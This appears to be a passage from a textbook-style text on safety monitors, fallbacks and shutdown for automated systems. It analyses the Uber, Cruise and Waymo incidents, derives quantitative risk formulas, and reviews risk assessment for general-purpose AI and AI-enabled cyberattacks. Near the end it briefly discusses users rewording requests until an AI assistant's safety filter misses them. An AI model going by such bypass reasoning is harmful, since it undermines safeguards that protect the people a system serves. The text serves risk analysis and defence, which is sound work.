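The checker that Salako and Muhammad describe depends on the positions of tracked objects, and it can make the wrong decision even when a position is correct. In their invented log, it intervenes unnecessarily when an object is 22.4 metres away and approaching at 7.3 metres per second. Two checks later, the object is 20.9 metres away and approaching at the same speed, and the checker fails to intervene when it should.

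Suppose 100 dangerous situations arise, 60 because the car's software misses an object and 40 because it plans badly around one it has detected. A perfect backup controller that uses the same object detector prevents only the 40. If it also has a separate sensor that detects 90% of the missed objects in time, it prevents another 54. But a sensor that reacts to anything solid may also make the car brake for a harmless object, and engineers may be tempted to limit when it can trigger braking.

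### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. In its final report the following year, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

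The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they had programmed a one-second delay before the car could respond. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the operator had been looking at her phone. When the delay ended, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency-braking system while its own software was driving.

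A rough calculation separates the effects of the perception error and the delay in braking. From 43 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop, so it would have had to begin braking about 1.4 seconds before the impact. Because of the perception error, the software recognised the danger with only about 22 metres left, too late to prevent the collision. Immediate full braking at that point would still have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, but the delay prevented this.

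The F-16 system also delays its response to avoid false alarms, but it acts while the aircraft can still pull up. Uber's system waited a full second no matter how little time remained.

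## Shutting down when stopping can itself do harm

Uber's test car should have braked as soon as its software detected the danger. In other situations, stopping creates a new danger, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a collision or block an ambulance. Shutting down is a safeguard only if the machine has a safe state and can reach it in time.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational machines

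A *fail-safe* machine goes into a safe state when part of it fails. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. A *fail-operational* machine keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, because stopping would be dangerous. It needs a backup that the same failure doesn't disable.

| Machine | Effect of simply switching it off | Safe state | Time available or needed |
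|---|---|---|---|
| Metal press | The ram stops | Ram stationary | A fraction of a second |
| Car in a live lane | The car becomes an obstacle | Parked away from traffic | Seconds to minutes |
| Aircraft in flight | The crew loses power or control | On the ground at an airport | Minutes to hours |
| Ventilator | The patient may stop breathing | Patient breathing by other means | A few minutes at most |

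Even a press has to stop before the worker's hand reaches the ram. If a light beam 0.4 metres in front of the ram detects a hand moving towards it at 2 metres per second, the hand arrives 0.2 seconds later. A press that stops in 0.15 seconds protects the worker, but if a worn brake increases the stopping time to 0.25 seconds, the ram is still moving when the hand reaches it.

An aircraft's flight controls and a ventilator have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. A hospital can back up a ventilator with a battery, a second ventilator and a hand-operated pump. A driverless car can stop within seconds almost anywhere, but it needs working brakes, steering and sensors to reach a good place to stop.

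### What a shutdown constraint specifies

A *shutdown constraint* is a rule that makes a machine stop under stated conditions. It has five parts, shown here with invented values for a press and a driverless shuttle.

| Part | Press | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A hand breaks the light beam | A camera fails, or the shuttle hits something |
| Who or what may invoke it | The beam sensor or any worker | The monitor, a passenger, remote staff or the police |
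| Time allowed | 0.2 seconds | Half a second to start braking, one minute to park |
| State to reach | Ram stationary | Parked out of traffic, or stationary at once after a collision |
| Conditions for restarting | A worker sees that the press is clear and resets it | Staff confirm that the fault is gone and nobody is under the shuttle |

The shuttle may not find a parking space within a minute, so its rule also needs a fallback, such as stopping in its lane with hazard lights on. Many people can stop either machine but few can restart it, which makes sense because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a premature restart.

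### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the state an automated car should reach when shutting down the *minimal risk condition*, and the process of reaching it the *minimal risk manoeuvre*. The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, and J3016 states that safety is outside its scope.

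UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane on a motorway while the person at the wheel does something else. The system normally gives that person at least ten seconds to take over. If nobody responds, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally decelerating at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres during the ten seconds and another 160 while braking. After stopping, the car must stay where it is until someone moves it manually.

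The robotaxi company Cruise (2024) described five levels of response in a filing to California's regulators.

| Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|
| Harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits and return for repair |
| Fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pull over at the roadside |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system, away from places such as junctions |
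| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

The car with the worst failure stops in the most exposed place, because it can no longer reach a better one.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her at 18.6 mph. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent reconstructed what followed in a report that forms part of Cruise's filing.

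| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision, but locates it at the side of the car instead of the front |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
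| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software had tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the other car hit her. Just before its own car hit her, the lidar sensors supplying the collision detector detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the car. The rule for a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane, rather than make the emergency stop required for a front collision.

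The car was already in that lane. But the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and drove on. If the software had identified the collision's location correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Cruise's rule treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so the failure to classify the pedestrian did not affect the car's response. The designers had allowed for doubt about what the car had hit but not about where that object was. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never tracked them. The check that ended the manoeuvre compared the rotation of the wheels and did not depend on recognising her.

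The car waited a twentieth of a second before driving on. Koopman argues that it should have waited for its remote staff, who connected within five seconds. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise's designers to favour moving out of the way. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October. On 24 October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the second movement. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found no intent to mislead. They reported that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over poor internet connections, but had not mentioned the dragging.

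### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its decision, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood in the road waiting.

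*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts describe over 1,500 stalled cars, but they probably confuse stops with vehicles. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars.

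The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

For a single car, asking for confirmation costs a short wait. An invented example shows why the same rule can fail for a fleet:

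1. Seventy remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, which makes 50 requests a minute.
2. In a power cut, 800 of those cars want confirmation after every four minutes of driving. Even if every call got through at once, they would make about 178 requests a minute.
3. The staff can answer only 140, so each car gets an answer every 800 / 140 = 5.7 minutes. It drives for four of those minutes and stands for 1.7. At any moment, about 240 cars are standing in the road.

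That result is optimistic because it assumes the staff ignore the other 2,200 cars. If the 800 cars instead sent a request after every ten minutes of driving, the staff could serve the whole fleet without a lasting backlog.

Stanford CIS describes stopped robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and notes that staff may have to free particular cars before others. This is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

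Extra staff could not have helped a car without a connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. If so, the power cut was a common cause that disabled both the traffic lights and the cars' link to the staff who were supposed to help with those lights. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

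Experts drew different lessons. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem was operational management and that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection. He blamed regulators for requiring one and argued that less human involvement would be safer.

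Waymo's remedy partly follows Riggs's approach. The company now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the load on staff, but it also removes some checks that might have caught a wrong decision.

The Cruise car moved before anyone could advise it. A car that may have a person underneath it should wait for advice, because the situation is rare and moving could kill. Many Waymo cars waited at dark traffic lights for advice they may not have needed. Hundreds of cars may request advice at once in that situation, so they need a safe response that doesn't depend on receiving it.

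### People as the fallback

Many designs rely on a person to take over when the software fails. In the Cruise investigation, Exponent assumed that drivers need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. At 25 mph, a car covers 22 to 34 metres in that time. Those figures are for people already driving. Someone reading a message has to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, which is why Regulation No. 157 allows ten seconds.

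People also pay less attention when the software rarely needs help, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. A person in the car is more useful when a danger lasts longer. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. This is plausible because the car started from a standstill and took seven seconds to stop again.

Remote staff have less information and depend on a connection. They can help a car that has already stopped, but even Cruise's five-second connection is too slow to prevent a collision that develops in one or two seconds. Remote staff also make mistakes, as Waymo's assistant did about the school bus in Austin.

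KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars, according to figures from a city hearing that March. CBS News adds that about 70 are on duty at any time, so each covers about 43 cars. Waymo said it could increase the number to meet demand but would not say how many people it had added for emergencies, and a sudden power cut leaves little time to call in extra workers.

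The emergency phone line had a similar backlog. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times during the power cut and that one waited 53 minutes. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco's fire department says remote staff sometimes cannot move a car, so a quick answer may not clear the road. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations.

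### Stopping a whole fleet

An operator can stop all its cars at once, and a regulator can order it to. The number of accidents is often weak evidence for stopping them. The Cruise crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. At 95% confidence, one injury in that distance is compatible with a true rate from one per 200 million miles to slightly more than one per million miles.

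The cause of the crash was much stronger evidence of danger than the number of crashes, because every car with the same software could misjudge a similar collision and drive on, with possibly fatal results. Cruise's chief executive nevertheless kept the fleet running, calling the crash extremely rare and citing the company's overall record, a decision Koopman criticises. Cruise's cars continued to operate in California for three weeks, until the DMV suspended them.

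A suspension also does harm if the cars are safer than the drivers who replace them. At the crash rates Waymo publishes, about 12 more vehicles a week would be in injury crashes if people drove its fleet's miles instead. A regulator can reduce this harm by stopping only the dangerous part of a service. For example, California's order against Waymo applied only to freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

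When a fleet of driverless cars shuts down, the cars need somewhere to stop. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives a timeline of the December power cut. At 4 pm, Waymo said it was still serving the city. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and the company paused the service at 6 pm. Its cars then had to pull over or return to their depots in waves through streets that were already jammed, and an earlier pause would have put fewer of them in the way.

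### What justifies a restart

A fleet can restart because the trigger has passed or because its operator has corrected the cause. Waymo resumed service in San Francisco the day after the power cut began, once most of the power was back, but it was still installing the software changes two days later. Another large power cut before it finished could have caused the same backlog. Koopman wants regulators to go further and require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

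Cruise developed software that would have kept the car stationary in the October crash, and promised to install it in every driverless car before restarting operations. A successful replay of one crash shows that the company has corrected that fault, but it doesn't give a failure rate. To show from driving data alone that such injuries happen less than once in five million miles, at 95% confidence, Cruise would need 15 million miles without one, and it can't collect those miles while its fleet is parked.

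A company can therefore return in stages, beginning with human safety drivers, whom the DMV's suspension still allowed. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over crash reports that omitted the dragging. It also had to report every 90 days which safety benchmarks it had to meet to maintain or expand its operations, and which results would make it reduce them. Setting those limits in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. Cruise later ceased operations, so its case provides little evidence of how well such benchmarks work.

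### How readily a system should shut down

The argument for a low shutdown threshold is that a missed danger usually does far more harm than an unnecessary stop. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the expected harm from continuing if it is, and S the expected harm from stopping. If stopping removes the danger, the system should stop when p × H > S, that is, when p > S / H.

Suppose that when a self-driving car continues into a real danger, it injures someone one time in ten. On a quiet street, where one stop in 100,000 injures someone, the car should stop if the chance of danger exceeds 0.01%. In a motorway lane, where one stop in 1,000 injures someone, the threshold rises to 1%. A single threshold for both places would cause too many stops on the motorway or too few on the street.

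Critics of low thresholds object that S includes delayed ambulances and traffic jams as well as the risk to the stopped car, and that it rises when many cars stop together. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that seven months after the power cut, Lurie complained to the state that Waymo's cars had made the holiday traffic worse.

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore or override a shutdown. The following invented figures describe a fleet that faces 100 real dangers a year and lets its staff dismiss alarms.

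| Threshold | Real dangers detected | False alarms | Real alarms that staff dismiss | Dangers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 100 | 2% | 88 |
| Low | 99 | 10,000 | 20% | 79 |

The more sensitive system detects more dangers but avoids fewer. Designers can make the same mistake as the staff in this example, as Uber's engineers did when they delayed braking.

As with detectors of unfamiliar inputs, engineers can keep the threshold low if the first response is mild. They can also make some shutdowns impossible to override, such as those after a collision with a person. To choose the thresholds well, they need to know how much harm the stops cause. At the hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

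## Calculating the risk of the whole system

A system with a safety net can do harm in three ways: the learned component fails inside the operating limits, it fails outside them and the monitor doesn't detect it, or the fallback causes an accident. An analyst can add up these three risks to see whether the safety net makes the system safer.

### Three terms

Each demand falls either inside or outside the limits, and the fallback takes over whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The chance of harm per demand is

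risk = (1 − q)(1 − f)a + q(1 − d)b + [qd + (1 − q)f]h

The example uses invented values and treats every failure as harmful.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of demands outside the limits | 0.001 |
| a | Failure probability inside the limits | 10⁻⁵ |
| b | Failure probability outside the limits | 0.1 |
| d | Share of outside demands that the monitor detects | 0.95 |
| f | False-alarm rate inside the limits | 0.01 |
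| h | Chance that a use of the fallback ends in harm | 10⁻⁵ |

Without a monitor, the risk is 0.999 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. With one, it has three parts:

| Source of harm | Calculation | Risk per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Failure inside the limits | 0.999 × 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Undetected failure outside them | 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.50 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fallback | (0.00095 + 0.00999) × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
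| Total | | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The safety net cuts the risk to about a seventh. Two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from ordinary operation, so even a perfect monitor would only reduce the total to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. The developers would have to improve the component itself to reduce the risk further.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes the assumptions and recalculates the total.

| Change | Risk per demand |
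|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The monitor detects 50% of outside demands instead of 95% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One demand in 100 is outside the limits instead of one in 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Every undetected outside demand is also a failure | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The fallback does harm once in 100 uses | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 1% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The false-alarm rate is 10% and the fallback does harm once in 100 uses | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

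The result in the fourth row can occur without any change in the measured rates. Of 1,000 demands outside the limits, the component fails on 100 and the monitor misses 50. If the errors are independent, the component fails and the monitor misses the demand in about five cases. But all 50 missed demands could be among the 100 failures, and testing the monitor and the component separately would not reveal this.

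If the fallback does harm once in 100 uses, the system is more dangerous with it than without it. False alarms cause over 90% of the fallback's harm in that case, because they are about ten times as common as real alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the risk to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. In the original example, the false-alarm rate doesn't affect the risk because using the fallback is exactly as risky as letting the component continue inside its limits.

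The safety net reduces risk only if h is below about 0.0087 (one in 115), which is the chance that the component would fail if the system ignored an alarm. An operator who has measured only the monitor's detection rate therefore cannot tell whether the monitor reduces risk.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several safeguards fail at once, as when none of the driverless train's six cameras can detect an obstacle.

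Suppose that 4% of the demands outside the limits come in thick smoke, in which the component always fails and the monitor never raises an alarm. On the other demands outside the limits, both perform well enough to keep the averages at 10% failures and 95% detection. Undetected failures now make up 4.06% of outside demands instead of 0.5%, and the total risk more than triples to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, although only one in 25,000 of all demands comes in smoke.

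The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the model. The example gave the fallback a single probability of harm, but it is easier to carry out safely after a false alarm on a clear road than after a real alarm. If a car pulls over using the same blinded cameras, it might do harm in 10% of the real alarms. Those alarms alone would contribute 0.00095 × 0.1, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the total would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, the same as with no safety net. Testers should therefore measure the fallback's probability of harm in the conditions that trigger it.

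Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with a *beta factor*, the share of a part's failures that also disable its duplicates. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and the beta factor is 5%, both fail with probability

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

If the two channels failed independently, both would fail only once in a million demands. Adding a third identical channel would reduce the probability of system failure, with shared causes included, by just 2%, because those causes would disable the third channel too.

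For pumps and valves, engineers can base the beta factor on maintenance records from similar equipment. A new learned component and its monitor have no such records, so their developers have to count joint failures in tests.

### Updating the estimate in operation

The share of demands outside the limits is an average, so the current risk may be much higher or lower. A *Bayesian network* can update the risk estimate as evidence arrives. In this diagram, each node stands for something uncertain, such as the weather or the state of a sensor, and arrows show which nodes directly influence others. Each node has a table that gives the probabilities of its possible values for every combination of values of the nodes that influence it.

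For example, a small network could link "outside the limits" to "alarm" and "failure". Before any alarm, the chance of being outside the limits is 0.1%. An alarm raises it to 8.7%, the same as for the detector of unfamiliar inputs, which has the same error rates. If a weather service's fog report has already raised the chance to 10%, the same alarm raises it to 91%. The system can then slow down in the first case and stop in the second.

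An operator can also use a fleet's records to revise the probabilities. In the example, the expected alarm rate is 1.09% of demands. If the recorded rate is 2%, either false alarms have roughly doubled, which hardly changes the risk, or about one demand in 94 is now outside the limits, which raises the risk to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Both explanations fit the alarm count, so someone has to review a sample of the alarms to tell which is correct.

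Arshadizadeh and colleagues built a Bayesian network for platooning, in which automated vehicles follow a lead vehicle driven by a person. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and SafeML, the method that compares new inputs with the training data, marks each reading as reliable or unreliable. The Bayesian network combines this rating with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors to calculate the probabilities of six states, each with a recommended action. If the most likely state is a critical failure of the sign reader, the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control.

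The team tested the design in simulation with a standard collection of over 50,000 German traffic-sign images. The table gives the probabilities of three of the six states when the distance and sensor readings were normal.

| Sign reading | Speed | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Critical failure of the sign reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Within the limit read | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| Accepted | Above it | 10% | 32% | 4% |
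| Marked unreliable | Within the limit read | 2% | 13% | 54% |
| Marked unreliable | Above it | 3% | 18% | 42% |

In one case, the network misclassified a 30 km/h sign as 60 km/h while the vehicle was travelling at 40 km/h. SafeML's warning changed the most likely state in the risk calculation from "fully safe" to a critical failure, and the vehicle switched to its fallback.

The published results with SafeML list only ten cases. SafeML flagged all six signs that the network misread, but also two of the four that it read correctly. The paper mentions occasional misses without giving a rate, so these results cannot provide the detection rate for a risk estimate. The team considers the false alarms harmless because the fallback is not disruptive, but this is an assumption about h that would need evidence in a real platoon.

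The paper also doesn't explain where the Bayesian network's probabilities came from. The network gives a 32% chance of elevated risk or worse even when the sign is accepted, the speed is legal and the distance is safe. If that were a measured frequency, the platoon would be too dangerous to run. The probabilities are more useful for choosing between responses than for estimating how often the vehicles would crash.

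### The case against numerical risk assessment

Critics argue that such a calculation is a poor basis for deciding whether a system is safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. The estimate includes only the scenarios that someone listed.
2. Analysts have to invent many of the inputs.
3. The result looks more precise than the inputs allow.
4. Some accidents come from interactions in which no part has failed.

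The first premise is true of any fault tree or event tree. The three-term estimate is a little less vulnerable, because its "outside the limits" category can include situations that nobody has imagined. But the analyst still needs to know how common those situations are and how often the component fails in them.

Experience with the complete system can check the risk estimate without relying on a list of scenarios. By the zero-failure bound, 200,000 demands without harm would support a total risk below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, whatever the possible causes of harm. If harm occurred several times, the analyst would know that the estimate was too low or had omitted something. This check answers the critics where the tolerable risk is fairly high. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, no feasible trial could show whether the missing scenarios matter.

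When inputs are invented, analysts can replace each single value with a range. The following ranges are also invented, and the false-alarm rate stays at 1%.

| Input | Favourable value | Unfavourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Demands outside the limits | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Failure probability inside | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure probability outside | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Detection rate | 98% | 80% |
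| Chance of harm from the fallback | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Resulting risk per demand | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The results differ by a factor of about 100. Sensitivity analysis often changes one input at a time, which here would understate how high the risk could be. Moving any single input from its original value to the unfavourable one raises the risk to at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, a fifteenth of the risk when all five are unfavourable.

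A wide range can still be enough for a decision. If misses and failures are independent, this system meets a limit of one in 1,000 and exceeds a limit of one in a million at every value in the range. A limit of one in 10,000 falls within the range, so the analyst needs more data. This reasoning holds only if the true values lie within the ranges, and people who are too sure of their estimates also tend to make their ranges too narrow, as reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study complained.

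To avoid false precision, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends estimating likelihood in broad bands, most spanning at least a factor of ten, instead of seeking exact probabilities for unprecedented events. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) adds that specific numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree. Two engineers who both call a fallback "fairly safe" may find, once they give numbers, that one means a 10⁻⁵ probability of harm and the other means 10⁻², a difference that determines whether the fallback is worth having.

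A safety case can also keep people from relying too heavily on a numerical estimate, because it presents the estimate alongside the reasons for believing it. Dong and colleagues begin their safety case with a systematic study of hazards. They then use fault trees to divide the system's safety target among its functions, and test whether the learned component meets its share. They propose monitoring the main parameters in operation so that the argument can change with the evidence.

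Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors who want to make a convincing safety case may define the system's use too narrowly, and that one false claim can undermine the whole argument. An independent reviewer could look for both problems, but would need access to the developer's data.

### Accidents without a failed part

The fourth premise is associated with Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification, because the parts together fail to keep the system within safe bounds.

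The San Francisco power cut is close to such a case, because the danger came from hundreds of cars following the same rule at once. A fault tree for a single car could contain an accurate failure rate for every part and still omit the blocked streets.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the harms to prevent and a diagram of who or what controls each process. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. The answers for the handover to a fallback controller might be as follows.

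| Type of unsafe action | Example | Place in the three-term estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The monitor misses the fog | Undetected failures |
| Given when not needed | The car stops on a clear motorway | Harm from the fallback |
| Given too late | The alarm comes when the car can no longer brake in time | Easily missed, because a late alarm may count as a detection |
| Ended too soon | The learned component takes over again while the car is still in fog | None |

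The method has exposed a gap in the formula, which assumes that the fallback stays in control. An analyst could add a fourth term for the risk that the learned component resumes control too early. If this happens after 2% of real alarms and the component then fails 10% of the time, the extra risk is 0.00095 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, or 13% of the original total.

This hybrid approach seems better than either method alone. STPA can find accident scenarios in which no part breaks, but it doesn't rank them by how much money and attention they deserve. Numerical estimates can help with that where data exist. Leveson's objection remains strong where people and organisations adapt to each other, because there may be no sound basis for estimating the probability that a company under commercial pressure will relax a safety rule.

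### Systems with no fixed task

A pedestrian detector performs a single task, but a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot that can also operate other software, may write a poem for one user and computer code for the next. Such a system has no clear limits, so its developer may be unable to say which requests fall outside them.

The three terms still have rough equivalents. A filter can serve as the monitor and a refusal as the fallback, although a refusal can also do harm, for example when someone needs urgent medical information. However, the developer lacks a stable operational profile.

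Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer to one in a million ordinary requests and to one in ten requests designed to bypass its safeguards. If one request in ten million is designed to bypass them, the overall rate of harmful answers is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. If one in 1,000 is, the rate is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times as high for the same assistant.

The developer can't solve this just by measuring last month's requests. If someone finds a wording that works, other people may copy it, so the profile of requests depends partly on the system's failures. Unlike fog, a user can also keep changing a request until the monitor misses it. A filter that stops 95% of harmful requests has a 92% chance of letting through at least one of 50 independent attempts.

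Failures can also range from a bad joke to an attack on a power station, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of harm. For these reasons, analysts of general-purpose AI usually estimate the risk of particular scenarios rather than the risk of a random request.

Wisakanto and colleagues look for scenarios by going through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and other systems, and the parts of society that it could harm. They include harm from successful performance as well as from errors, since an assistant that competently helps a criminal has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Assessors then break each scenario into steps:

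P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The probabilities come from tests, theory, comparable events and expert judgement. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor could use that as partial evidence for the probability of one step, after considering how closely the test resembled the scenario. Assessors choose from nine likelihood levels. The highest covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. They then choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

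Multiplying broad probability bands produces a much broader one. If each of three steps has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the scenario's probability is between one in a million and one in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this imprecision in order to cover more kinds of risk. They acknowledge that the estimates depend on subjective judgement, may not be perfectly reproducible and cannot fully address unforeseen risks.

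The framework's summary also doesn't show how risks add up across scenarios. For each group of hazards, it reports only the highest risk level of any scenario, so that averaging can't hide a serious danger. But if 200 scenarios each have a probability of 10⁻⁵, the probability that at least one occurs could be as high as 0.002. The summary can therefore rank concerns, but unlike the three-term estimate, it doesn't give a total.

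### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues attempt a more detailed calculation for criminals and governments that use AI in cyberattacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains why this field is difficult: data are scarce, the technology changes quickly, and an attack can spread from one system to others. Murray and colleagues avoid the missing operational profile by fixing the type of attacker, target and method in each of nine scenarios. They then estimate

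yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As a hypothetical example, if 100 groups each made 50 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeeded, and each success caused $200,000 of damage, victims would lose $40 million a year. If AI increased each of these four factors by half, the annual loss would grow about fivefold, to $203 million.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, such as breaking in and then moving through the victim's network. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can give a badly wrong estimate of the attack's chance of success, because the attacker's skill is a common cause of success at every step. Suppose half the attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and half are novices who succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50%, and multiplying it across six steps suggests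 that 1.6% of attacks succeed. The true figure is 27%, almost entirely because of the experts. Murray and colleagues try to account for this dependence by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

Their estimates come from a procedure with several stages:

1. They estimate each factor without AI from past attacks and reports, and an expert reviews the result.
2. They rank the tasks in two collections of computer-security tests by difficulty.
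3. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range.
4. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again.
5. A computer draws thousands of random values from the resulting distributions and combines them into a distribution of yearly losses.

This takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts.

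For the scenario that both groups assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. This helps explain why the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher. The human experts may also be wrong, since nobody has measured the true values.

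In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected loss. The estimate fell in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The team attributes the decreases partly to the language model's estimates that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the average. Some of the apparent reduction in risk may therefore have come from the estimation method.

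Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their models' exact figures. The models assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, leave out improvements in defence, and account for rare but enormous losses only indirectly. They also cannot represent entirely new kinds of attack. They are more useful for showing which assumptions determine whether the increase in risk is small or large.

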